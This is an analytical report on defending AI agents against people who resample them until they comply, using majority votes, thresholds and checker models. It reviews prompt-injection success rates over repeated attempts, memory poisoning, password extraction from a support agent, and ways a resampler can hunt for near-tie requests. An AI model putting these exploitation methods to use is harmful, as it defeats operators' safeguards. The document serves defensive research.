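| Study | Votes | Measured agreement | Predicted if all requests were equally random |
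|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan, comparisons | 1 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| | 3 | about 90% | 95.1% |
| | 11 | about 95% | 99.9% |
| Larsen, refusals | 1 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| | 3 | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| | 5 | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| | 10 | 97.8% | above 99.9% |

In both studies, the first few votes help, but later votes help far less than predicted. For Yagubyan's comparisons, the formula with an average flip rate predicts that an eleven-vote majority will be a mismatch about once in 700 times, but the measured rate was about once in 20. Easy requests hardly needed a vote, so the early gains come from moderately difficult requests. The remaining mismatches are mostly near ties.

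In Yagubyan's results, the easy comparisons reached 90% agreement with a single run and 95% with three. The hard ones needed 15 votes to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50. The paper's abstract gives 15 as the number of votes that brings the hard comparisons to 95%, but the detailed results support 15 only for 90%. The detailed results are the better guide for planning a vote on contested decisions.

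The reference verdict is also uncertain on those hard items, because it comes from the same runs that supply the short votes. If the less likely of two answers has a probability of 0.46, it would win an outright majority of 50 runs about a quarter of the time, and the curve would then count agreement with it as success. The overlap is greater in Larsen's data, where 20 votes use every recorded run and so must agree with the reference perfectly. Both curves therefore measure how quickly a vote settles on the verdict of one finite batch of runs, not whether that verdict is correct.

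Eleven votes suits Yagubyan's purpose of ranking models on a benchmark, where a few wrong verdicts in a hundred do little harm. An agent exposed to repeated asking needs a much smaller error on each contested request. If each majority vote had a 5% chance of granting an unwanted refund, a customer who asked 14 times would more likely than not get one. The number of votes has to be based on p for the hardest requests the agent is meant to refuse, and for some of them no practical number will be enough.

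### Success over many attempts

Some AI developers' system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, now report how an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts. The figures concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. An outside resampler doesn't need to hide instructions, but both kinds of attacker keep trying until something works, so the figures show how far real success rates depart from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n.

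The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single prompt injection attempt against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

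Differences in p between cases would explain the gap. Suppose that 63% of the cases give way with probability 7.5% on each attempt and the other 37% never do. The expected success rates are then 4.7% after one attempt, 34.0% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, almost exactly as measured. The close fit is only modest evidence, because this mixture has two adjustable numbers to fit three measurements, and other mixtures would fit too. However, any variation in p would produce a gap in the same direction. An attacker fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is convex in p, so its average over unequal values of p is higher than its value at the average p. Average success therefore always grows more slowly when p varies between cases, because the cases most likely to give way tend to do so early, leaving the more resistant ones.

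Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports lower rates on a newer benchmark, also built with Gray Swan.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent tries at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The last column is also calculated. The gap for Opus 5 is small enough that rounding could explain most of it, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The gap is large for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Anthropic has since described a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on this benchmark.

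The testers had a pool of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, selected because they tended to work on several models, so fifteen attempts in this benchmark are probably fifteen different attacks. If so, the measured curve reflects both the model's randomness and differences between the attacks. An attacker who keeps resending one sentence could succeed more or less often than the curve shows, depending on that sentence's p.

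The same card contains more direct evidence that p differs between requests. In three further tests, the attackers refined their methods and made 200 attempts on each scenario in coding and in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, and 10 on each scenario in web browsing. Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. If every scenario had the average success rate, the first figure would roughly determine the second. The results below are for models with extended reasoning and without added safeguards.

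| Test and model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected at a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 126 |

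Every row falls well short of the uniform prediction. The computer-use result for Opus 5 is the most extreme. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all from a single scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, while all 2,600 attempts on the other 13 scenarios failed. A developer who looked only at the average would underestimate the risk in that one scenario fourteenfold and overestimate it in the other 13.

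The setting changes p as well. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Through the graphical interface, the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, that figure would have reached 98% after twenty attempts.

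We can't tell from these figures how much voting would help. The 15 successes against Opus 5 could come from 200 attacks that each work 7.5% of the time, in which case a majority vote of eleven samples would stop nearly all of them. Or 15 of the attacks could work every time and the other 185 never. A vote would then stop none of the 15, because every sample would reach the same bad conclusion. To tell these cases apart, the testers would have to resend each successful attack unchanged many times and count how often it worked.

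### Asking until the model complies

Larsen comes closest to measuring what happens when an outsider repeats a request, because the study sent each model identical requests repeatedly. In 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs (13%), the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. For each of these 454 pairs, Larsen used the share of runs that complied to calculate how many times someone would have to ask, on average, before the model complied. The median was two, and five queries were enough for 69% of these pairs.

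Larsen calculated these numbers from recorded responses, pooled over four temperatures, rather than by repeating each request until the model complied. With twenty runs per request, the lowest nonzero compliance rate the calculation can record is one in twenty, so the estimated number of queries never exceeds 20. A request with a true compliance rate of 1% would usually show no compliance and be left out. There are probably more exploitable requests than the 454 counted, and the missing ones would take more queries to exploit.

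Larsen takes the result as a sign that repeated asking can defeat even requests that a model usually refuses. But the median implies that for about half of the 454 combinations, two queries are enough on average, which means the model complies at least half of the time. Compliance is then its most common answer or tied for it, so an internal vote would not protect these requests and would make most of them easier to exploit. A vote would help with requests that the model rarely complies with. Where the compliance rate is below 20%, a resampler needs more than five tries on average against a single sample, and more than 85 against a vote of eleven, if partial compliance counts as refusal.

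The paper recommends voting over several samples for high-stakes decisions, but does not test it against someone who keeps asking. No other study described here has people restart a conversation with an AI seller, support agent or reviewer until they get the answer they want. A shop could run a basic version of that test by submitting each contested request to its own agent fifty times and counting the refunds. If the agent's true probability p of granting a refund were 0.4, the test would wrongly show a majority for the refund about 6% of the time. Requests refunded in close to half of the runs would need more runs before the shop could know whether a vote would protect it.

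## How should votes be counted when there are more than two answers?

When there are more than two answers, the shop's agent should grant a refund only if more than half of all its samples would grant it. If it acts on the most common answer instead, it can grant a refund that most of its samples refused, because refusals that differ in wording or detail count as separate answers.

### Plurality and majority

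Suppose the agent refuses the headphone refund with probability 0.5, offers store credit with probability 0.3 and pays in full with probability 0.2. Eleven samples might give five refusals, four offers of credit and two full refunds. Refusal then has a plurality (more votes than any other answer) but not a majority, which would take six. Self-consistency returns the plurality winner. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, contrast this with a "strong" majority rule, which gives no decision when no answer reaches half of the votes. They note that this happens very often when there are many options.

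List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extend Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting. They prove that if independent voters are each more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Each voter's probability of choosing correctly can be well below one half. In one of their examples, each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.35 and the four wrong ones with probabilities of 0.2 or 0.15. The correct option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, its chance of winning approaches certainty in the same way.

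### How fast the most likely answer wins

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give the speed of this convergence on a single request. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers. The chance that a vote of k samples misses the mode is at most

exp(−k((√p₁ − √p₂)² + ε)),

where ε is a correction that shrinks to zero as k grows, roughly as (log k)/k. They call (√p₁ − √p₂)² the margin. Earlier bounds grew with the number of distinct answers, which has no limit when a model writes free text. Feng and colleagues avoid this by merging the rarest answers into one whose total probability is still below p₂. Merging can only help the mode's rivals, so a limit on the error of the merged vote also holds for the real one.

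The square roots come from a short calculation. For any number s of at least 1, each sample gets a score of s if it ends in the runner-up, 1/s if it ends in the mode and 1 otherwise. The product of the k scores is at least 1 whenever the runner-up ties with the mode or beats it, so the chance of that is at most the product's average value, (1 − p₁ − p₂ + s·p₂ + p₁/s)^k. This average is smallest when s = √(p₁/p₂), where it equals (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^k, which is at most exp(−k(√p₁ − √p₂)²). With only two answers, (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)^k is the Chernoff bound (4p(1 − p))^(k/2) used earlier.

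An older way to measure the lead is the difference p₁ − p₂. Huang and colleagues derived a number of samples that corresponds to an error of exp(−k(p₁ − p₂)²/2). In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) prove the same expression multiplied by the number of rival answers. The table applies both measures to the shop's three options, without ε or that multiplier. List and Goodin computed exact values for the same three probabilities.

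| Votes, k | Exact chance that refusal is not the sole winner | Square-root margin | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 33.6% | 75.6% | 80.3% |
| 51 | 6.3% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| 101 | 1.3% | 7.7% | 13.3% |

Both bounds are cautious, and here the square-root version is only somewhat tighter. Its advantage is larger when both leading answers are fairly unlikely, because fewer samples land on either and the gap between them varies less by chance. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, again a difference of 0.2, the plain difference still requires 231 votes to bring the error down to 1%. The square-root margin requires 86, compared with 182 for the shop's options.

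To test the theorem, Feng and colleagues collected 100 answers per question from three open models and measured how quickly simulated votes settled on the mode. This rate correlated closely with the margin (0.86 to 1.00) and was 22% to 54% higher than the margin alone implies. Drawing the simulated votes from recorded answers guaranteed that the samples were independent, so the experiment supports the formula but cannot show whether a deployed agent's samples are independent.

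If a resampler wants an answer other than the runner-up, the relevant lead is the mode's lead over that exploitable answer, and the calculation above gives q(k) ≤ (1 − (√p₁ − √p)²)^k. With 101 votes, this limits the chance of a full refund to 0.09%, while the limit on the chance of any answer other than refusal is 7.7%. Most of the remaining error goes to store credit. If the exploitable answer is itself the mode, the theorem instead limits the chance that the vote returns anything else, which hurts the shop.

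### When safe answers split the vote

Suppose an agent grants a full refund with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely forms of refusal, such as citing the expired return window or suggesting the customer contact the manufacturer. If the software counts each form as a separate answer, each refusal has a probability of only 0.07, so the refund is the most likely answer. A plurality vote with ties broken at random then grants the refund 46% of the time with five samples, 66% with eleven and more than 99.7% with 101, even though each sample refuses with probability 0.7.

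Wang and colleagues attributed self-consistency's accuracy to correct answers agreeing with each other while wrong answers differ. When voting is used as a defence against repeated asking, this pattern is reversed, because the safe answers vary and the harmful one is always the same.

Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, prove a general result for this failure, which they call validity fragmentation. If one invalid answer is more likely than every individual valid answer by at least δ, the chance that plurality returns any valid answer is at most

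M·exp(−kδ²/2),

where M is the number of valid answers the model can give. When valid answers share a total probability ρ equally and a single invalid answer has the rest, the invalid one leads as soon as M exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ). For the shop, ρ is 0.7 and the limit is 2.33, so three equally likely forms of refusal are enough to put the refund in front.

Vaidya and colleagues tested plurality voting on questions about cause and effect that have several correct answers. Of 576 sets of sampled answers that each contained at least one valid answer, 226 (39%) had an invalid answer as the sole plurality winner. For one 7-billion-parameter model, plurality's accuracy stayed at 32.5% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 32. A program that checked each answer against the rules of the problem reached 57.9% with the same 32 samples, so plurality voting had failed to select valid answers that were among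 the samples. Nobody was trying to exploit these models, and causal questions with many valid answers are unusually prone to this problem.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested an agent that answered questions about company policy from a store of ten genuine memories and one false entry planted by an attacker. The agent answered each question five times, using a random selection of memories each time. Answers based on the false entry kept repeating the same claim, while the others varied in wording. When Sharma counted exact text, the false claim won in 93.3% of 15 scenarios. When the model that wrote the answers also labelled each one as correct, malicious or neither, and Sharma counted the labels, the false claim won in 13.3%. Both counts used the same five answers, so the difference came entirely from the counting method.

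Those percentages represent 14 and 2 of the 15 scenarios, each run once. Over 30 repetitions of each scenario, or 450 votes in all, the false claim won 37.8% of the time when labels were counted. Sharma did not repeat the exact-text count. If it had stayed near 93%, counting labels would have cut the false claim's win rate by a factor of about 2.5, compared with seven in the single run.

### Grouping answers by what they do

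Grouping answers by the action they lead to before counting them fixes this. All ten forms of refusal leave the money with the shop, so they count as one answer. The vote is then between a refund, with probability 0.3, and a refusal, with probability 0.7. A vote over eleven samples now results in a refund 7.8% of the time instead of 66%, so someone who keeps asking needs about thirteen tries on average instead of one or two.

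Votes are easiest to count when each sample ends by choosing from a short, fixed list of actions, because the answers then don't need sorting. If the answers are free text, another model can sort them by meaning. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses a prompt that treats "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as the same answer and looks for agreement between two answers out of three. But a sorting model can make mistakes, and a customer's story might influence it too.

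Even separate actions can split the safe vote. Suppose the agent refunds with probability 0.4, refuses with probability 0.35 and passes the request to a human with probability 0.25. Refunding is the most likely action, but 60% of samples would not pay. The agent can vote first on whether to pay and then, if the answer is no, choose the more common of the other two actions.

Grouping also adds together the probabilities of the different ways the agent can give in. If the probability is 0.3 for a full refund, 0.15 for a 90% refund and 0.1 for a voucher of equal value, the total is 0.55, so a majority vote would tend to favour giving in. If the shop tested only for full refunds, it would put p at 0.3 and miss this. The shop should measure p as the probability that the agent takes any action its policy forbids.

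Paying only when a majority of all votes grant the refund gives the same protection without having to sort the refusals. If fewer than six of eleven samples grant the refund, the agent refuses, however the other votes are divided. The two-answer formula for q(k) then applies exactly, with p as the total probability of paying.

### Requiring more than a majority

An agent can demand stronger agreement for an action that is risky or hard to undo, and otherwise take a safe default such as refusing or asking a human. If it needs at least t grants out of k samples, the chance that it pays is

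Σ C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k − i), summed over i from t to k.

Requiring unanimity means setting t = k, which reduces the sum to p^k. At p = 0.1, a unanimity rule with five samples grants the headphone refund once in 100,000 requests, compared with once in 117 for a majority rule.

Requiring unanimity to grant a refund wrongly refuses more honest customers than requiring a majority. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and each sample correctly grants it with probability 0.9. With five samples, a majority rule wrongly refuses the customer 0.9% of the time, and a unanimity rule does so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The next table shows the same trade-off for eleven samples.

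| Grants needed out of 11 | Improper refund, p = 0.1 | Improper refund, p = 0.4 | Improper refund, p = 0.6 | Justified refund wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00030 | 24.7% | 75.3% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 0.0000012 | 2.9% | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 0.00000005 | 0.6% | 11.9% | 9.0% |
| 11 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.004% | 0.4% | 68.6% |

Requiring eight grants out of eleven looks like a good choice here. At p = 0.4, it makes a refund more than eight times less likely than a simple majority does, and it wrongly refuses only about one justified request in fifty. It also helps with some requests for which a simple majority makes an unjustified refund more likely. As the number of samples grows, the share of grants settles at p, so an agent that requires t grants out of k samples ends up paying when p is above t/k. That threshold is 0.5 for a simple majority and 0.73 for eight out of eleven. At p = 0.6, adding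 votes while still requiring eight-elevenths of them to be grants makes the refund less likely.

Honest customers can also ask again. Under the five-sample unanimity rule, someone with a justified claim gets the refund within three tries 93% of the time, while the headphone customer needs 100,000 tries on average. But some honest customers will give up after one refusal, so passing split votes to a human may be kinder than refusing outright.

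In tests on agents, requiring unanimity also left many questions unanswered. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared majority voting with a rule that answers only when three runs agree. Majority voting raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led several runs to the same mistake. The unanimity rule raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but those models answered only 54% to 62% of the questions.

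Requiring unanimity does little when p, the probability that a single sample gives the wrong answer, is close to 1. If each sample grants an improper refund with probability 0.95, all eleven samples still grant it 57% of the time. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), language models were immediately unanimous on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

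The choice of threshold also depends on how many votes might be corrupt. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) groups a panel's answers by verdict and aborts unless enough agents share one. In a panel of ten that may contain two faulty agents, it requires five matching verdicts. Its method can then accept a verdict that leads by a single vote. This worked in tests, but the proof of correctness requires a lead of more than two votes. When an agent votes over its own samples, no sample is corrupted separately, but a persuasive customer message can sway them all at once.

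The default also has to be safe. Refusing a late return does the shop little harm, and the customer can appeal. But if someone asks the agent to freeze an account that a thief is emptying, a high threshold for acting may help the thief, because the default is to do nothing.

### Voting on a proposed answer

Watts and Sokol use a threshold differently in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model drafts a reply, and several independent checkers, which can be copies of the same model, each approve or reject it. If too few approve, the system discards the draft and writes another until one passes. Because the checkers vote on one draft at a time, safe replies can take thousands of forms without splitting the vote. Safe replies also do not have to be more common than harmful ones, as long as checkers are more likely to approve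 them.

Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let a_g and a_b be the probabilities that a checker approves a good draft and a bad one. If t of c checkers must approve, a good draft passes with probability

P_g = Σ C(c, i) a_g^i (1 − a_g)^(c − i), summed over i from t to c,

and P_b is the same sum with a_b. The share of released replies that are bad is

b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g).

If one check costs r times as much as one draft, the average cost of a released reply, measured in drafts, is

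(1 + c·r) / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g).

The numerator is the cost of writing and checking one draft, and the denominator is the chance that it passes.

For the headphones, b is 0.1. Suppose checkers approve a refusal with probability 0.9 and an improper refund with probability 0.2, each check uses 0.3 times the compute of a draft, and four of five checkers must approve. The system then pays out about once in 1,200 requests and uses three times the compute of a single draft. A majority vote of five uses five times the compute and pays out once in 117 requests. But if the customer's story also persuades the checkers, so that they approve the refund with probability 0.6, the system with checkers pays out about once in 26 requests.

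Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks, using small OpenAI models that are now old. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini agreed 62 times out of 100. With six checkers, 15.6% of released answers were wrong, at 6.61 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second, a customer tried to extract a password from a support agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent revealed it in 11 of 50 trials without checking, and in 3.2% of released replies with checking.

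The reported threshold is four approvals out of six, but the published numbers fit a threshold of three. With the approval rates measured on the mathematics task, the paper's formulas give 3.7% wrong answers at a cost of 8.8 for a threshold of four, and 15.4% at a cost of 6.5 for a threshold of three. On the password task, they give 0.4% for four and 2.2% for three, and the paper's stated prediction is 2.2%. A true threshold of four might therefore have performed considerably better than the published results. The improvement on the password task is also smaller than it looks, because only 15% of drafts (168 of 1,137) revealed the password during the test itself, compared with 22% in the earlier trials.

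The formulas above treat all bad drafts as equally easy to catch. Watts and Sokol also made a more cautious estimate that gives each sampled draft its own approval rate, because the most convincing bad drafts are the ones that get through. It predicted 17.2% and 4.2% bad replies for the two tasks, slightly more than they observed. Under this estimate, each tenfold cut in failures takes the equivalent of about 10 more drafts in the mathematics task and 13 in the password task. The simpler estimate gives about 4 for the mathematics task.

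The extrapolated rate of one failure in a trillion, at 109 and 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply, is hard to believe from so few sampled drafts. The proof behind it assumes the reply that checkers approve most often is safe, but a small sample might miss a rare, very convincing bad reply. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the assumption holds when there are so many possible replies.

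Someone who can keep asking would still defeat the system at the tested settings. If each try independently had a 3.2% chance of revealing the password, an attacker would more likely than not have it by the 22nd try. Writing new drafts until one passes also gives bad drafts more chances to get through within a single request. In the mathematics test, 156 of the 2,405 drafts were wrong but passed. If the system had given a fixed safe reply after the first rejection, about 6.5% of requests would have ended in a wrong answer instead of 15.6%, but 58% would have received no answer.

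## What happens when the decision is nearly a tie?

Extra votes reduce errors most slowly on requests where the decision is nearly a tie. In a large set of requests, these near ties therefore account for nearly all of the remaining errors as the number of votes grows, and someone who asks repeatedly can search for them.

### The average over many requests

On a single request, the chance that a vote misses the most likely answer falls exponentially with k, at a rate set by the margin. Feng and colleagues show that the average over a whole dataset falls much more slowly. Write g for a request's margin, (√p₁ − √p₂)², and f(g) for the density of margins across the dataset. They treat e^(−kg) as the error on a request with margin g, so the average error is

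∫ e^(−kg) f(g) dg, with g running from 0 to 1.

The factor e^(−kg) is close to 1 when the margin g is far below 1/k and close to 0 when g is far above 1/k. The average error after k votes is therefore roughly the share of requests with margins below 1/k.

In the case they consider most natural, f(g) is close to a/√g near zero, for some constant a. Substituting u = kg gives

∫ e^(−kg) a g^(−1/2) dg = (a/√k) ∫ e^(−u) u^(−1/2) du = a√(π/k),

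with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. Requests with larger margins add only an exponentially small amount. The average error then follows a power law, k^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many votes.

The inverse square root appears because the margin depends on the square of the lead. With two answers and a small lead d = 1 − 2p, the margin is about d²/2. If leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of all requests have a lead below 0.1, and so a margin below about 0.005. Feng and colleagues get the same density near zero when they spread the two top probabilities evenly over all possible pairs, and when they give more weight to pairs that account for most of the probability. If they make near-ties rare by weighting each request by gⁿ, the average error falls faster, as k^(−n−1/2), but still follows a power law.

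An exact calculation made for this report gives the same exponent for the refund agent. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 across improper requests, so that refusal is always the more likely answer. Averaging the binomial formula over p gives C(k + 1, (k + 1)/2) / 2^(k+2), which is close to 0.40/√k.

| Votes, k | Average chance of a wrong refund | Chance at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
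| 11 | 11.3% | 0.03% |
| 101 | 3.9% | 10⁻²² % |
| 1,001 | 1.3% | practically zero |

With 101 votes, about 98% of the wrong refunds come from the fifth of requests where p is above 0.4. Integrating e^(−kg) correctly shows how fast the error rate falls as votes are added, but the result is π times too high here because e^(−kg) is only an upper limit on the error.

Feng and colleagues compared the power law with votes drawn from recorded answers, using Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The fit was very good where the model's most common answer was correct, but weaker where it was wrong. Over whole datasets, errors followed a power law on free-response questions, but on multiple-choice questions they often fell and then rose. Feng and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions cluster on a few options, so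 a wrong answer is more often the most common one. A choice between "grant" and "refuse" is closer to the multiple-choice case.

The evidence is weakest for margins near zero, which produce the power law. Each margin is an estimate from 100 answers, and on an evenly split two-way question chance alone moves the measured lead by about 0.1. The density of margins was obtained by smoothing over at most 100 questions per dataset, and with so few points the smoothing itself affects the shape near zero. Any finite dataset also has a smallest nonzero margin, and once k is large enough to settle even that question, the decline becomes exponential again.

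Giving different questions different numbers of votes can improve average accuracy. Feng and colleagues show that if the margins are known in advance and have the 1/√g density, the best allocation makes the average error fall roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is now the average number of votes per question. It does this partly by giving no votes to questions with margins below a cutoff, because votes correct more errors elsewhere. But a shop that divided its votes this way would leave the closest decisions to a single sample, which would make repeated asking more effective on those decisions.

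### Choosing the closest call

Suppose the shop has improved its agent until every improper request has p below one half. A resampler can still look for the request where p is highest. At p = 0.49, a vote of 101 samples grants the refund 42% of the time, a vote of 1,001 samples 26% of the time, and a vote of 10,001 samples 2.3% of the time. To keep the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds to 5%, the shop would need about 27,000 samples per request, compared with 11 at p = 0.1.

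No way of counting the votes avoids this. Take any rule that looks at no more than k samples, and let a_j be the chance that it grants the refund when j of the k samples do. Its overall chance of granting is

G(p) = Σ a_j C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from 0 to k.

A rule that stops early also fits this form, because it is equivalent to a rule that draws the remaining samples and ignores them. If the rule refuses when every sample refuses and grants when every sample grants, then G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1. G is a polynomial and therefore continuous, so it must equal one half at some p between 0 and 1. At that p, each try has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of five tries succeeds 97% of the time.

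Changing the threshold only moves the crossing point. A simple majority puts it at p = 0.5, requiring eight grants out of eleven at about 0.68, and requiring all eleven at about 0.94. An agent that refuses every request has no crossing point, but it denies refunds to all the customers who deserve them.

More votes narrow the uncertain range. With 11 votes, a majority's chance of granting lies between one third and two thirds when p is between about 0.44 and 0.56. With 101 votes the range is 0.479 to 0.521, and with 10,001 it is 0.498 to 0.502. Each hundredfold increase in votes narrows it about tenfold. No other rule using k samples has a steeper G at p = 0.5. The slope there is a weighted sum of the a_j, with positive weights for j above k/2 and negative weights for j below it. The sum is therefore largest when a_j is 1 for j above k/2 and 0 for j below it, which is a majority vote.

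The argument proves that such a p exists, but not that any actual request has it, because p may jump when the wording changes. If the policy allows returns for thirty days and the order record shows the date, the agent may grant almost every request on day 30 and refuse almost every one on day 31. But under a rule like "late returns for good reason", the customer can make the reason a little stronger or weaker. There is probably a version that splits the samples somewhere between a reason the agent nearly always rejects and one it nearly always accepts.

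The resampler can find a near-tie without seeing the individual votes. If an agent with 101 votes gives both answers to the same request within a few tries, the probability p that a single vote favours a given answer is almost certainly close to one half. Each try is also a real request, so the resampler may get the answer it wants before it has worked out which request is nearly tied.

### One canonical answer

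Computer scientists have studied a similar aim under the name pseudodeterminism. A pseudodeterministic algorithm makes random choices but, for each input, returns the same "canonical" solution with high probability (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017, *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*). Gat and Goldwasser introduced the idea for problems with many valid solutions. One such problem is to find a number below a given prime that is never the remainder when a square is divided by that prime. About half of the candidates qualify, so random guessing finds one quickly, but different runs find different ones. Gat and Goldwasser's algorithm returns the same one nearly every time.

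Goldwasser and colleagues note that, after enough amplification, no efficient program that sees only the outputs can tell such an algorithm from a deterministic one. An internal vote is meant to make the agent look deterministic to someone who resamples it, and it would if every request had a clear favourite. If p were never above one third on an improper request, then by Chernoff's bound, 287 votes per try would keep the chance of any success in a million tries to at most 5%.

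That guarantee has to hold for every input, and nobody can promise that for an agent. The designer of a number-finding algorithm can work out which solutions are valid and write a rule that picks one. A vote can only estimate the unknown p from the samples. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, note the same difference when they extend the idea to learning algorithms, whose input is a probability distribution they can observe only through random draws.

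When the decision is nearly a tie, it can be impossible to guarantee a single canonical answer, however many samples one draws. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for estimating a coin's bias, meaning its unknown chance of heads, to within ε from k tosses. No algorithm can do this in a way that, for each possible bias, returns one particular estimate with probability at least two thirds.

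The proof lines up coins whose biases rise in steps of 1/(10k) across a range wider than 2ε. The tosses of two neighbouring coins are so alike that the chance of any given output differs by at most 0.1 between them. Each coin produces its own canonical estimate with probability at least 0.67, so it produces its neighbour's with probability at least 0.57. If the two estimates were different, these probabilities would add up to more than 1, so they must be the same. Every coin in the line therefore has the same estimate, which cannot be within ε of both ends of the range.

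The argument also applies to verdicts. If an agent refuses at p = 0, grants at p = 1 and has a canonical verdict at every value in between, two neighbouring values of p must have different canonical verdicts, which the same comparison rules out. Dixon and colleagues also show that two canonical estimates are enough. Their method estimates the bias to within ε/2, using on the order of 1/ε² tosses, and rounds to the nearest multiple of ε. Allowing two canonical answers doesn't help with a refund decision, because a list of two verdicts already contains both "grant" and "refuse".

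### The cost of a repeatable verdict

Impagliazzo and colleagues require less than a canonical answer, and their requirement can be met, but only with many coin tosses. Their rule must distinguish a coin with bias 1/2 − γ from one with bias 1/2 + γ, with at most a one-in-sixteen chance of error. Two runs on fresh tosses must also give the same verdict except with probability ρ, even when the true bias lies between those two values. The runs share a random seed, which could also be a defence on its own. An ordinary majority vote can't meet the agreement requirement however many votes it uses, because two runs at p = 0.5 disagree half of the time.

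They prove that any rule that passes needs on the order of 1/(γ²ρ²) tosses. Once the seed is fixed, the probability of a given verdict is a polynomial in the bias. It is below 1/4 at one end of the range and above 3/4 at the other, so it equals 1/2 somewhere in between. With k tosses, its slope is at most proportional to √k, so it stays between 1/3 and 2/3 over a stretch of length at least proportional to 1/√k. A bias picked at random from the range falls in that stretch with probability at least proportional to 1/(γ√k), and two runs then disagree with probability above 4/9. The overall chance of disagreement is therefore at least proportional to 1/(γ√k), and keeping it below ρ requires the stated number of tosses.

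If the result doesn't have to be repeatable, the number of tosses grows only as 1/γ² times the logarithm of one over the allowed error. For γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about a hundred tosses, compared with about a million when repeatability is required.

Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers*, reduce the average number of tosses needed to tell a coin with bias p₀ from one with bias at least p₀ + ε, again with verdicts that agree across runs except with probability ρ. When the biases are not close to zero, the worst case still takes on the order of 1/(ε²ρ²) tosses, but the average falls to the order of 1/(ε²ρ). In both cases, limiting the chance of a wrong verdict to δ adds a term of log(1/δ)/ε², whereas earlier methods multiplied the terms for agreement and accuracy together.

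Choosing the dividing line between the verdicts at random and stopping as soon as the evidence is clear reduces the average number of tosses. If the bias is at distance D from the line, it takes on the order of 1/D² tosses to tell which side it is on. The random line is rarely very close to the bias, so most runs stop early and only a few need the full number. For ρ = 0.01, repeatability then multiplies the number of tosses by about 100 on average, rather than 10,000.

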